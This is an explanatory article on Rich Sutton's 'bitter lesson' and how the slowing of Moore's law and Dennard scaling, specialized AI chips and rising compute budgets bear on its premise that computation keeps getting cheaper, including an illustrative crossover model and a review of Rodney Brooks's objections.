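# The bitter lesson and the end of cheap computing: Moore's law, specialized chips and rising budgets

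## Sutton's essay and the trends that made computing cheap

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, in artificial intelligence (AI) research, methods that can use ever more computation outperform methods built on researchers' own understanding of a task in the long run. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), published it on 13 March 2019 in an essay of just over a thousand words. Looking back on seventy years of AI research, Sutton (2019) wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods of the first kind "are ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

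A general method, in Sutton's sense, keeps improving as it gets more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations. He names two families: search, in which a program works through many possible moves or answers, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to data or experience. A knowledge-based method relies mainly on what its designers know about the task. Sutton's historical evidence includes chess, where deep search on special hardware beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where search combined with self-taught evaluation of positions succeeded twenty years later. Statistical models also overtook hand-coded phonetics in speech recognition, and neural networks displaced hand-designed edge and feature detectors in computer vision. In his reading, built-in knowledge helped at first in each case, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from the rival approach that scaled with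 compute. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost.

Sutton's argument depends on a growing supply of computation. If the supply stayed constant, he concedes, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. He names Moore's law as the ultimate reason for the lesson, then immediately broadens it to a "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation". He also claims that massively more computation becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". A researcher who builds in knowledge can therefore get better results during the project but be overtaken soon afterwards. Sutton gives neither a halving time for the cost nor a length for the project. Six days after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson*, arguing in part that the exponential trend was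 running out. Whether it was depends on which trend one means, since "Moore's law" commonly refers to at least four.

### Four trends under one name

The oldest of these trends is the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964. Each point, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, showed how many components a chip held when the cost per component was at its lowest. The number doubled every 12 months, and Moore extended the line to 65,000 components by 1975. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, he argued that unit cost fell as the number of components per circuit rose. In 1975 he lowered the expected pace to a doubling about every two years, which people now call Moore's law. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines it as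 a doubling "with minimal rise in cost". Cost has been part of the law from the beginning, which helps to explain why people use the name loosely for any exponential fall in the cost of computing.

Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so a square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat however many transistors it contains. The rule held until about 2006.

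Before then, most computer buyers noticed the speed of a single processor rather than either of these. That speed is how fast one processor works through one sequence of instructions. It depends partly on the clock rate, the number of cycles per second, and partly on how much the processor does in each cycle. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that single-processor speed on standard benchmarks grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, before slowing in the early 2000s. Growth at that rate makes a processor more than 600 times faster after 16 years.

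Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Its inverse is the cost of computation. In AI, the usual unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and a job's compute is the total number it uses. A hypothetical chip that costs $10,000 and performs 10^14 FLOP/s has a price-performance of 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, and in one day at full speed it delivers about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP. If the next chip performs the same number of FLOP/s but costs $5,000, price-performance has doubled, even if the two chips have the same number of transistors and the same clock rate. The measure excludes the cost of electricity and cooling.

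### Dennard scaling, step by step

The four trends rose together for several decades, largely because of Dennard scaling. A transistor in a modern chip is a switch. Current flows through a short channel of silicon when the voltage on a control electrode, called the gate, passes a threshold. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. A circuit of these switches changes state by storing or releasing a small amount of electric charge. The circuit's capacitance is the amount of charge it stores per volt.

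Robert Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how a transistor behaves when it is scaled down. They divided its voltages and all its dimensions, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor k. They also made the concentration of the impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties k times higher. Because voltage and distance shrink by the same factor, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the electrons travel at the same speed.

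Length and width each fall by a factor of k, so the area of a circuit falls by k², and k² times as many circuits fit on the same chip. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. Voltage and current also fall by k. A circuit's switching time is capacitance times voltage divided by current, which changes by (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k, so the circuit can run k times faster. The power it draws is voltage times current, which falls by k². Because power and area per circuit fall by the same factor, power per unit of area does not change.

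One can reach the same result by way of energy. Each switching event costs an amount of energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, which falls by k³. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) sets out the product term by term:

power per area = circuits per area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage² = k² × (1/k) × k × (1/k²) = 1

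A typical value of k for one generation of chips was 1.4. A chip from the next generation therefore had twice as many circuits, each 1.4 times as fast, but used the same power and, according to the National Research Council, cost about the same. Buyers got nearly three times as much switching per second for the same money.

Dennard and colleagues also tested the rule. They built transistors with k = 5, cutting the insulator from 100 to 20 nanometres, and compared their current and voltage curves with those of the larger device. After rescaling both axes by five, the curves were quite similar, though more accurate data from larger devices on the same chip showed that electrons moved about ten percent less freely in the more heavily doped silicon. One property, the way the current tails off once the gate voltage drops below the threshold, did not scale at all. The researchers accepted this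 as unavoidable at room temperature and worried about it mainly for memory chips. Mark Bohr (2007) wrote in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that their rules became a roadmap for the semiconductor industry, which produced a new generation of technology about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Why voltage stopped falling and clocks stalled

Industry never followed Dennard's rules exactly. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts so that new chips would work in existing systems. They could do this because they had moved to CMOS, a circuit style that draws power almost only when switching. Voltage then fell along with transistor size for about a decade. But designers were also raising clock rates by about a factor of 2 per generation, where the rules gave 1.4. Clock rates rose faster than transistor speeds largely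 because designers gave the processor less to do in each cycle. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that power density rose thirtyfold over the period. By the time voltage could fall no further, the fastest processors were already close to the physical limit for air cooling, which the National Research Council put at about 130 watts per chip.

The floor comes from heat. A switched-off transistor is a barrier to electrons, and the threshold voltage sets the barrier's height. Electrons vary in energy, though, and a few always get over. The spread of their energies depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Expressed as a voltage, it is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. According to the National Research Council, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold. Leakage was too small to matter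 at the old thresholds of around 800 millivolts, but lowering the threshold to 400 would multiply it by about ten thousand.

Engineers could not simply lower the supply voltage and leave the threshold voltage alone, because a circuit's speed depends on the gap between the two. By the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of total power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) explained in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that lowering both voltages further would have raised the total power needed for a given performance. Chilling the chips would help, but for most systems the gain is far too small to justify it. Current also leaks through the insulator when it is only a few atoms thick. New materials such as hafnium oxide reduced that problem and let transistors keep shrinking, but they did not change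 the thermal limit.

The results are different if the voltage stays fixed. The table compares the two cases, with values for k = 1.4 in brackets. The figures use Dennard and colleagues' assumption that circuits still get k times faster.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circuit | 1/k² (0.51) | 1/k² (0.51) |
| Capacitance | 1/k (0.71) | 1/k (0.71) |
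| Switching speed | k (1.4) | k (1.4) |
| Energy per switching event | 1/k³ (0.36) | 1/k (0.71) |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² (0.51) | 1 (1) |
| Power per unit of area | 1 (1) | k² (1.96) |

A full-sized chip with the higher clock rate would draw twice the power of its predecessor, and the one after that would draw four times as much. Even at an unchanged clock rate, power would rise by a factor of 1.4 per generation, because the number of circuits doubles while the energy of each switching event falls only by a factor of 1.4. To limit power, designers gave up the rise in clock rates. The clock frequency of ordinary processors stopped increasing in 2007, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*. In its 2009 roadmap, the industry expected the fastest single processors to do no more than double their clock rate per decade.

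Gains in energy efficiency also slowed, though less sharply. Jonathan Koomey reported in 2010 that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century. In 2016, he and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time after 2000 had been about 2.6 years. Over a decade, efficiency grows roughly 80-fold at the older pace and roughly 14-fold at the newer one. The trend lines that Shape of Code fitted to the switching energy of individual transistors show a similar slowdown, from a fall of about 40% a year in the earlier period to about 20% a year in the later one. Efficiency therefore kept improving exponentially after Dennard scaling broke down, but at a much lower rate.

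### How the trends came apart

Transistors kept shrinking after 2005, and designers had to find a use for them other than making a single processor faster. Doubling a processor's hardware improved its performance by only about 50%, a relationship known at Intel as Pollack's rule, and power consumption rose faster than performance. The National Research Council reports that, after adjusting for differences in manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the older i486 but consumed 23 times the power. Several simple processors do more work per joule than one complex processor, so designers put multiple cores on each chip. Transistor counts kept rising, while the speed of each core barely changed.

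A 2006 projection by Dennard and colleagues shows how far the two trends can diverge. If manufacturers lowered the voltage a little and solved some problems of variability, they could go from the 65-nanometre to the 32-nanometre generation with four times as many processors per chip, each about 32% faster, at the same total power. A program that splits into independent parts would run up to five times as fast, while one that has to run as a single sequence would gain only the 32%.

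Price-performance can also improve faster than transistors shrink, and roughly this happened in the early years of chipmaking. Gordon Moore (1975) reported in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* that the lines on a chip narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Lines one-fifth as wide fit about 25 times as many components in the same area. Yet cost per function fell "several thousand-fold" over the same years, in Moore's words as reproduced by WikiChip. Larger chips explain part of the difference. Cost per function is not quite the same as cost per operation, but its fall shows that prices can drop mostly for reasons other than smaller features.

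Chip design can also improve price-performance. A National Research Council comparison of chips made with similar manufacturing technology found that those built for a single application were about a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors, though the council conceded that the data were somewhat dated. A group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that a climate supercomputer with custom chips would need 2.5 megawatts, compared with 179 megawatts for a machine of equal performance with general-purpose chips. Whether these gains in performance per joule become gains in performance per dollar depends on how many chips are made. Designing such a chip cost $20 million to $50 million at the time. A $50 million design adds $50,000 to the price of each chip if a thousand are made, but $50 if a million are made. A manufacturer can also raise price-performance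 without any engineering by cutting its profit margin.

If the price of a chip rises as fast as its transistor count, Moore's law in the narrow sense continues, but each transistor costs the buyer as much as before. A chip that does more but runs hotter also needs a more expensive power supply and cooling, so the end of Dennard scaling affects the cost of computation even though Dennard scaling is not itself a statement about cost.

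Sutton gives the ultimate reason for the lesson as Moore's law, "or rather" the falling "cost per unit of computation", which is the inverse of price-performance. He does not always distinguish the two. In his passage on speech recognition, he writes simply that massive computation became available through Moore's law. His premise requires neither faster clocks nor, strictly speaking, smaller transistors; the 1997 chess program, his first example, relied on special hardware. A stalled clock rate or a slower doubling of transistor counts is evidence against his premise only to the extent that it slows the fall in the cost of an operation.

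## What the argument needs from falling costs

Sutton wrote an essay, not a proof, but his argument divides into three premises and a conclusion:

1. The compute available to researchers grows exponentially.
2. General methods keep improving as they get more compute.
3. Knowledge-based methods improve at first, then level off or improve only slowly.
4. Therefore, general methods overtake knowledge-based methods.

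A slowdown in hardware affects only the growth of compute. How much it weakens the argument depends on how literally one takes the claim that knowledge-based methods "level off". If they stop improving, general methods eventually win at any steady rate of growth, even if compute doubles once a century. If they keep improving slowly, compute has to grow fast enough for general methods to gain on them. Sutton also expects the extra computation to arrive soon after a typical research project ends, so his claim requires more than an eventual win. A researcher has good reason to use a knowledge-based method if the better general method is eighty years away.

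The argument also assumes that researchers have to choose between building in knowledge and exploiting computation. Sutton concedes that the two "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other and because built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. Where researchers can do both with little sacrifice, the growth rate of compute matters less to what they should do.

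### Two readings of the growth premise

"Available compute grows" can mean that each operation gets cheaper, so a fixed budget buys more every year (the price reading). It can also mean that researchers use more operations every year, regardless of who pays or why (the quantity reading).

Sutton has described the trend both as a falling cost of computation and as a growing quantity of it. His essay appeals to falling cost, but the overtaking itself requires only that more computation becomes available. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute, he wrote that computer power per $1,000 doubles every 18 months. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's report on one of his talks, *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'*, also refers to an exponentially falling cost. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) wrote instead of "steady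 exponential increases in computer power", though they still credited Moore's law and its generalizations. They added that computer power is never infinite. They argued that using it efficiently becomes more important as the supply grows, because compute then determines more of a system's performance.

Simple arithmetic connects the two readings. The compute a project uses is its hardware budget times price-performance times running time. If running time stays the same, compute grows by the growth factor of price-performance times that of the budget. For example, if price-performance grows by 1.2x a year and budgets by 2x, compute grows by 2.4x. Because the factors multiply, we have to compare their logarithms to see how much each contributes. On that scale, cheaper hardware accounts for 21% of the growth and larger budgets for 79%.

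If operations get cheaper, a researcher on a constant grant only has to wait to get more computation. If they do not, somebody has to decide to spend more every year, and only those who can pay benefit. Sutton's word "inevitably" is therefore easier to defend on the price reading than on the quantity reading. But if prices stopped falling, the price reading would be false, while the quantity reading would still hold as long as budgets grew enough to compensate.

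For most of the history of computing, the distinction between falling prices and rising spending hardly mattered. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) estimates the total stock of computing in the United States by multiplying each year's investment by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought, then subtracting depreciation. Almost all the growth in that stock came from falling prices, because investment rose much more modestly and computers lose their value quickly. To estimate the compute used for AI, Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that AI's share of the total was constant. They doubted this assumption, citing the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of the graphics processors used in AI, which was equivalent to 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If revenue is a fair proxy, spending was shifting towards AI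 hardware, and AI's compute grew faster than falling prices alone would explain.

### How long a lead lasts

A small illustrative model, which does not come from Sutton or his critics, shows how sensitive the overtaking is to the growth rate. Performance is in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength in chess and Go. A player rated 300 points above an opponent can expect about 85% of the points in a match.

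Let the knowledge-based method start H points ahead. The general method gains b points for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows by a factor g each year. The rival gains r points a year through its designers' work. One year's growth in compute is log₁₀ g of a tenfold step, so the general method gains b log₁₀ g points a year and the gap closes by b log₁₀ g − r. The number of years until it overtakes is therefore

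T = H / (b log₁₀ g − r)

If the denominator is zero or negative, it never overtakes.

The table uses an arbitrary lead of 300 points and b = 242, the gain that Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found for chess in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Doubling every twenty years is a pessimistic rate of progress for ordinary processors, and 4.17x a year is an estimate of growth in the compute used to train AI models.

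| Growth of compute | General method's gain per year | Years to overtake if r = 0 | Years to overtake if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every twenty years (1.035x a year) | 3.6 points | 82 | Never |
| Doubles every two years (1.41x a year) | 36 points | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| 4.17x a year | 150 points | 2.0 | 2.1 |

If the rival does not improve, the general method needs about 17 times as much compute to make up 300 points, and the growth rate only determines how long that takes. At the faster rate it takes eight years, which is longer than most research projects but well within a career, so it roughly fits Sutton's description. At the slower rate the general method still wins eventually, but it takes 82 years, which does not fit his description.

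At the slow rate, a rival that improves by even 10 points a year changes the outcome. The general method gains 3.6 points a year, so it falls another 6.4 points behind each year. With these numbers, it overtakes the rival only if compute doubles in less than about 7.3 years. The wait rises steeply well before that limit, from 11 years to 37 if the doubling time lengthens from two years to four. If compute grows 4.17x a year, the rival's progress makes almost no difference.

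The formula does not depend on why compute grows. If price-performance doubles only every twenty years, a laboratory can still double its compute every two years by raising its hardware budget by 37% a year. By the time the general method closed a 300-point gap with a static rival, the budget would be 13 times as large. If price-performance doubled every two years, the laboratory could get the same result without raising its budget.

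The model assumes that only the general method benefits from compute. If the rival also benefits, b is the difference between the two rates, and overtaking takes longer. Treating b as constant is also a simplification, because a program close to perfect play has little room to improve.

### How closely performance has followed compute

The value of 242 comes from a study that tested how far computing power accounts for progress in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Much earlier work had used spending on information technology as a stand-in for computing power, but spending is a poor measure because this year's chip may cost the same as last year's and do much more. Thompson and colleagues therefore measured the computing power of the systems directly and compared it with their performance.

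Tenfold more compute went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. MIT News' *Q&A* with Neil Thompson gives an improvement of a third of a degree for temperature forecasts three days ahead. Across the five domains, computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance.

In each domain, compute had to grow exponentially for performance to improve by equal steps. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from one computer to two adds 73 points, while going from 100 to 101 adds about one. Someone who added one machine a year would soon see almost no progress. Doubling the number of machines at regular intervals keeps the gains constant, and for decades buyers got such growth largely through falling prices. MIT News reports that the compute used in weather models has risen a trillionfold, or twelve tenfold steps. If the relation had held throughout,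 that increase would have improved three-day forecasts by about four degrees.

These results are good evidence that performance rises with compute, and they give a plausible size for the effect in two of the games Sutton discusses. But they do not compare general methods with knowledge-based ones, and they include no estimate of r. Weather prediction is an awkward case for Sutton because conventional forecasting models have kept improving with compute even though they contain a great deal of human knowledge, in the form of equations that physicists wrote down. The third premise is safest where built-in knowledge takes the form of rules that extra computation cannot improve.

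### Chips and budgets from Deep Blue to AlphaGo

The programs behind Sutton's chess and Go examples are IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo's chips were about 100 times better than Deep Blue's and that it used about 75 times as many of them, for roughly 7,500 times as much computing power.

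A doubling every 18 months, the rate in Sutton's slides, would have multiplied compute by about 6,500 over those nineteen years. The total growth roughly matches his trend, but the trend was supposed to hold for a constant budget. Better chips increased compute only 100-fold, a doubling every 2.9 years. On a logarithmic scale, the extra processors account for 48% of the growth. At 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, the better chips would add 492 points and the extra processors 461.

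Using the number of processors to measure spending assumes that a processor cost about the same in both systems. The result also depends on which chips are counted. Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, so including the chess chips makes its total 17 times as large. The even split between better chips and more chips is therefore a rough estimate.

Thompson and colleagues found that the chess and Go systems became more expensive in the years before their victories, so neither victory came simply from waiting for a fixed budget to buy more computing power. Higher spending already supplied about half of the growth in computing power in Sutton's own showcase, at a time when hardware was still getting cheaper quickly. The abstract of a talk in Argonne National Laboratory's *Microelectronics Colloquium*, which was to compare data on computing power with "Sutton's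 conjecture", states that increases in computing power are becoming more expensive as Moore's law fades.

If AlphaGo's designers had relied on better chips alone, compute would have grown by 1.27x a year instead of 1.6x. In the crossover model, with b = 242 and a rival that does not improve, the general method would then have needed about 12 years instead of 6 to close a 300-point lead.

### Correlation and cause

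Compute and performance both rose for decades, and two steadily rising quantities correlate closely whether or not one causes the other. Much of the progress in chess would also correlate with the calendar year. Software improved at the same time as hardware, so comparing performance with compute alone can credit hardware with gains that came from better programming.

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds b Elo points, better software adds s points a year on any machine, and compute grows by a factor of g each year. A graph of Elo against the base-10 logarithm of compute then has a slope of b + s / log₁₀ g, which overstates the effect of compute. If compute doubles every two years and software adds 10 points a year, the slope is about 66 points too high, so a true effect of 176 points per tenfold increase would look like 242.

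Thompson offered two replies to the general worry in his interview with MIT News. The first is that organizations test whether more computing helps before they buy a large computer. Weather forecasters, for example, check whether running a model for twice as long improves its predictions before they pay for a machine that can finish the longer run in time for the forecast. The second is that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration expanded its computing in large jumps, and its forecasts improved sharply when it did. Gradual progress in software would not produce improvements that coincide with those dates. But an agency might introduce a new model along with a new machine, in which case the improvement reflects both.

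*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) held chess software fixed and changed only the machine. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played against slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs, then matched the speeds to historical computers. With the compute of a 486 desktop processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 reached about 2,850 Elo, Kasparov's level. In 1997, Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level. Hippke estimated that modern algorithms were worth a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. He estimated the error in his compute figures at about 20% and certainly below 50%, which is small compared with factors of that size.

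His figures also allow a rough check on b. Stockfish 8 had about 3,400 Elo at 100,000 million instructions per second and 2,850 at 68 million. Between those points, a tenfold cut in compute lowers the rating by about 174 points, clearly less than 242. That is close to the 176 in the example above, but the agreement is partly luck, since the studies cover different programs and ranges of speed. With b = 174 and compute doubling every two years, the general method needs 11.5 years to close a 300-point gap, even if its rival doesn't improve. If the rival gains 10 points a year, the general method can overtake it only if compute doubles in less than 5.2 years.

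Testing with a fixed program can also make compute look less important than it is. Thompson told MIT News that forecasters keep redesigning their algorithms to use 10 or 100 times more power, rather than just running an old program on a faster computer. Such a redesign shows up as better software, but it would have been pointless without the faster hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes an experiment to separate the two, using Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, as the old program and a recent Stockfish as the new one. If the new program does well on 1995 hardware, its algorithms really are better, but if it loses its advantage there, it has mainly adapted to faster machines. The proposal also warns against comparing a very expensive old computer with a cheap new one, which would mix up progress with differences in budget.

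Researchers are another input that grew over the period. Douglas and Verstyuk model the output of AI research, Y, as

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where K is the stock of computing, L is the number of people in relevant occupations and A is productivity. They did not fit the exponent of 0.2 to AI results. They took it from the accounts of US research and development organizations, where about 80% of value added goes to employees, on the standard economic assumption that each input earns what it contributes. With that exponent, a doubling of computing every two years contributes one doubling of output every ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents have grown. Their index of performance on machine-learning tests doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years. They suggest that one reason may be that AI's compute grew faster than the total stock. Their model makes labour important to progress,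 but it describes the output of a whole field, so the exponent cannot stand in for b, which describes the response of a single method.

Large language models make the shared trend easier to remove, because developers release models of very different sizes at about the same time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression controls for release period and developer. Tenfold more training compute raised the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69% correct answers. Because of these controls, the passage of time alone cannot explain the gain, though the largest models may also have had better data or more careful engineering.

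Across all the models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even after the controls, the most efficient tenth of models from the main developers got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. For the best models, however, training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The top model's compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic improvements shared across the field were worth a factor of 7.5. Efficiency mattered more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

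These algorithmic gains mean that a general method can improve without more compute, a possibility the crossover model leaves out. They are not gains for knowledge-based methods, because all 809 systems learn from data. Mertens and colleagues still expect that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate, because progress would then depend much more on better techniques.

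## The objection that cheap computing was ending

If computing had almost stopped getting cheaper around 2019, general methods would now be gaining on their rivals as slowly as in the slowest case of the crossover model. Brooks thought hardware was heading toward such a slowdown. Several of the six numbered points in *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton, concern the human knowledge that goes into neural networks and their training data, and the rest concern cost and hardware.

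He complained that only "very large companies with very large budgets" could supply the computation that many networks needed. Individuals and even large university departments could no longer afford it, and he thought this was unsustainable for AI.

He wrote that some computer architects saw the doubling time for the amount of computation on a single chip moving "from one year to twenty years". He added that since Dennard scaling broke down, machines have drawn more power as they perform better. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Many small robots therefore could not even run a trained network, let alone train one. Architects were responding with special-purpose chips, which in his view tie the hardware to one network design and require more human analysis. He concluded that researchers should judge a method by all the resources it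 uses, including human ingenuity, and by its carbon emissions.

Brooks argued that chips had nearly stopped improving and that the remaining improvement required more power. In his view, special-purpose chips would not solve the problem, because they only move the human work elsewhere. He concluded that a research programme relying on ever more computation would become too expensive, and impossible on small machines. His argument depends mostly on the twenty-year figure, for which he named no source. He also gave no figure for the price of a transistor or an operation, although Sutton's claim was that the cost of computation was falling.

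### What Brooks had conceded in 2017

Two years earlier, Brooks had explained in *The End of Moore's Law* (2017) why transistors could not keep shrinking. A digital circuit only has to tell yes from no. He compared this to asking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. One can keep halving the pile, down to a single grain, and still answer the question. Brooks thought chipmakers had nearly reached that limit. Features 5 nanometres wide would span only about 20 silicon atoms, and below that size quantum effects start to dominate.

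His figures still showed steady progress. Feature sizes fell from 10 micrometres in 1971, on Intel's first microprocessor, to the 10 nanometres he expected in early 2017. A thousandfold reduction in width allows a millionfold increase in density, which is 20 doublings in 46 years, or one every 2.3 years. He put the current interval at a little over two years. He was forecasting an end to the trend, but none of these figures is close to a doubling time of twenty years.

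Brooks also discussed a chart of calculations per second per constant dollar that the investor Steve Jurvetson had posted. Its points included code-breaking machines of the 1940s, and the last two were graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do additions and multiplications on streams of data. Brooks agreed that the growth was still exponential, but he objected that the chart had switched from conventional processors to processors with several cores and then to GPUs. He called this "a bit of a sleight of hand" because "exactly what is being measured has changed".

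The complaint is fair for ordinary software, since a GPU does little for a program that is not mostly arithmetic. It is much weaker for neural networks, which, as he pointed out, happen to suit GPUs very well. Calculations per second per dollar is also a measure of price-performance, the inverse of the cost in Sutton's argument. So in 2017 he accepted the trend that Sutton would later rely on and disputed only whether to call it Moore's law.

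Brooks even expected the end of Moore's law to bring a "golden new era of computer architecture." While conventional processors kept doubling in performance, unusual designs had little chance. The Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, two experimental computers with roots in MIT's AI laboratory, failed because ordinary computers soon overtook them. Brooks mentioned Google's chips for neural networks as an early sign of the new era, but in 2019 he counted chips of this kind as part of the problem.

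### Where the twenty years came from

The twenty-year figure probably comes from John Hennessy and David Patterson, computer architects who helped develop the simple processor designs of the 1980s. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019), published one month before Brooks's reply, includes a chart of processor performance. The article grew out of their June 2018 lecture as winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The chart shows how fast processors run a standard set of programs that work mainly with whole numbers, compared with a VAX-11/780, a computer from 1977.

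| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1986: processors with complex instructions | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 1986 to about 2002: processors with simple instructions | 52% | 1.7 years |
| After the end of Dennard scaling: several cores per chip | 23% | 3.3 years |
| As the gains from more cores ran out | 12% | 6.1 years |
| Most recent period, labelled "End of the Line" | 3% | 23 years |

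The doubling times in the table follow from the growth rates. Hennessy and Patterson rounded theirs, giving 20 years for the most recent period. Their figure of 2.5 years for the earliest period does not fit growth of 22% a year.

Patterson had used the same figure at a conference in September 2018. According to IEEE Spectrum's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018), he told engineers that "single program performance only grew 3 percent" in the previous year, "so it's doubling every 20 years". This matches the figure Brooks attributed to "some computer architects". The one-year end of Brooks's range is not on the chart, where the fastest doubling took about a year and a half. Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. If Brooks took the one-year figure from there, his range combines two different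 measures, the number of components on a chip and the speed of a single program.

That speed is also a poor measure of what he described, "the amount of computation on a single chip". A chip with eight cores can do eight times as much work as a chip with one, even if no single program runs faster. Brooks himself wrote in 2017 that multicore chips had preserved the version of Moore's law based on operations per second.

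### Why single programs stopped getting faster

Hennessy and Patterson trace the slowdown to two kinds of waste, one of which is work discarded after a wrong guess. To save time, a modern processor core starts on later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, and may have 60 in progress at once. About 15 of these are branches, where the program's next step depends on a result. If that result is not ready, the processor guesses the next step, and it discards the work if the guess is wrong. To guess all 15 branches correctly 90% of the time, it has to guess each one correctly 99.3% of the time, because 0.993 to the 15th power is about 0.90. Few ordinary programs are that predictable. On a set of test programs, an Intel Core i7 discarded 19% of its instructions on average.

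Adding cores leads to the other kind of waste. If a share s of a program's running time has to happen in sequence, Amdahl's law gives the most that N processors can speed it up:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If 1% of a program's work must run serially, 64 processors make it about 39 times as fast (Hennessy and Patterson put it at about 35), and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times as fast. The cores that sit idle during the serial part still draw power.

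Neural networks mostly avoid both problems. Their main operation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices has a million entries, each the sum of a thousand products. No entry depends on any other, and the program fixes in advance which numbers it will need, so the processor rarely has to guess. If only 0.01% of the work has to happen in sequence, 64 processors are nearly 64 times as fast as one. The speedup is smaller in real programs because processors have to exchange data, but designers can still use extra transistors for more arithmetic units.

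Hennessy and Patterson therefore limited their pessimism to general-purpose processors. The same article describes Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator in use since 2015. On average across six common tasks for trained networks, it was 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and used less than half the power. A general-purpose processor improving by 3% a year would need 114 years to become 29 times as fast.

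The twenty-year figure therefore does not describe the hardware that matters for neural networks. But the TPU result alone is not enough to support Sutton's premise that computing will keep getting cheaper. The result covers running trained networks, not training them, and a buyer can switch from general-purpose to specialized chips only once. After that, computing gets cheaper only if the specialized chips keep improving.

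### Fifteen times behind Moore's law

In the talk that IEEE Spectrum reported, Patterson made a separate claim about transistors, that chips were "a factor of 15 behind where we should be" under Moore's law. In the article, Hennessy and Patterson compare the transistor density of Intel's processors with Moore's 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years. Density began to fall behind the forecast around 2000, and the gap had grown to about 15-fold by 2018.

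A 15-fold shortfall is a much milder slowdown than it sounds. Eighteen years at Moore's pace would bring nine doublings, or a factor of 512. Dividing that by 15 leaves a factor of about 34, which is roughly five doublings, or one every 3.5 years. The estimate is rough because the starting date is vague and the data cover a single manufacturer, but transistor density was still growing by about 22% a year when Patterson declared Moore's law over.

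If compute had grown at that pace and budgets had stayed flat, the general method in the crossover model would take 14 years to close a 300-point gap with a rival that does not improve, compared with 8 years at Moore's pace. Against a rival that gains 10 points a year, it would take 28 years instead of 11. General methods would still win, but much later than Sutton suggested when he said that the extra computation arrives in slightly more than the length of a research project.

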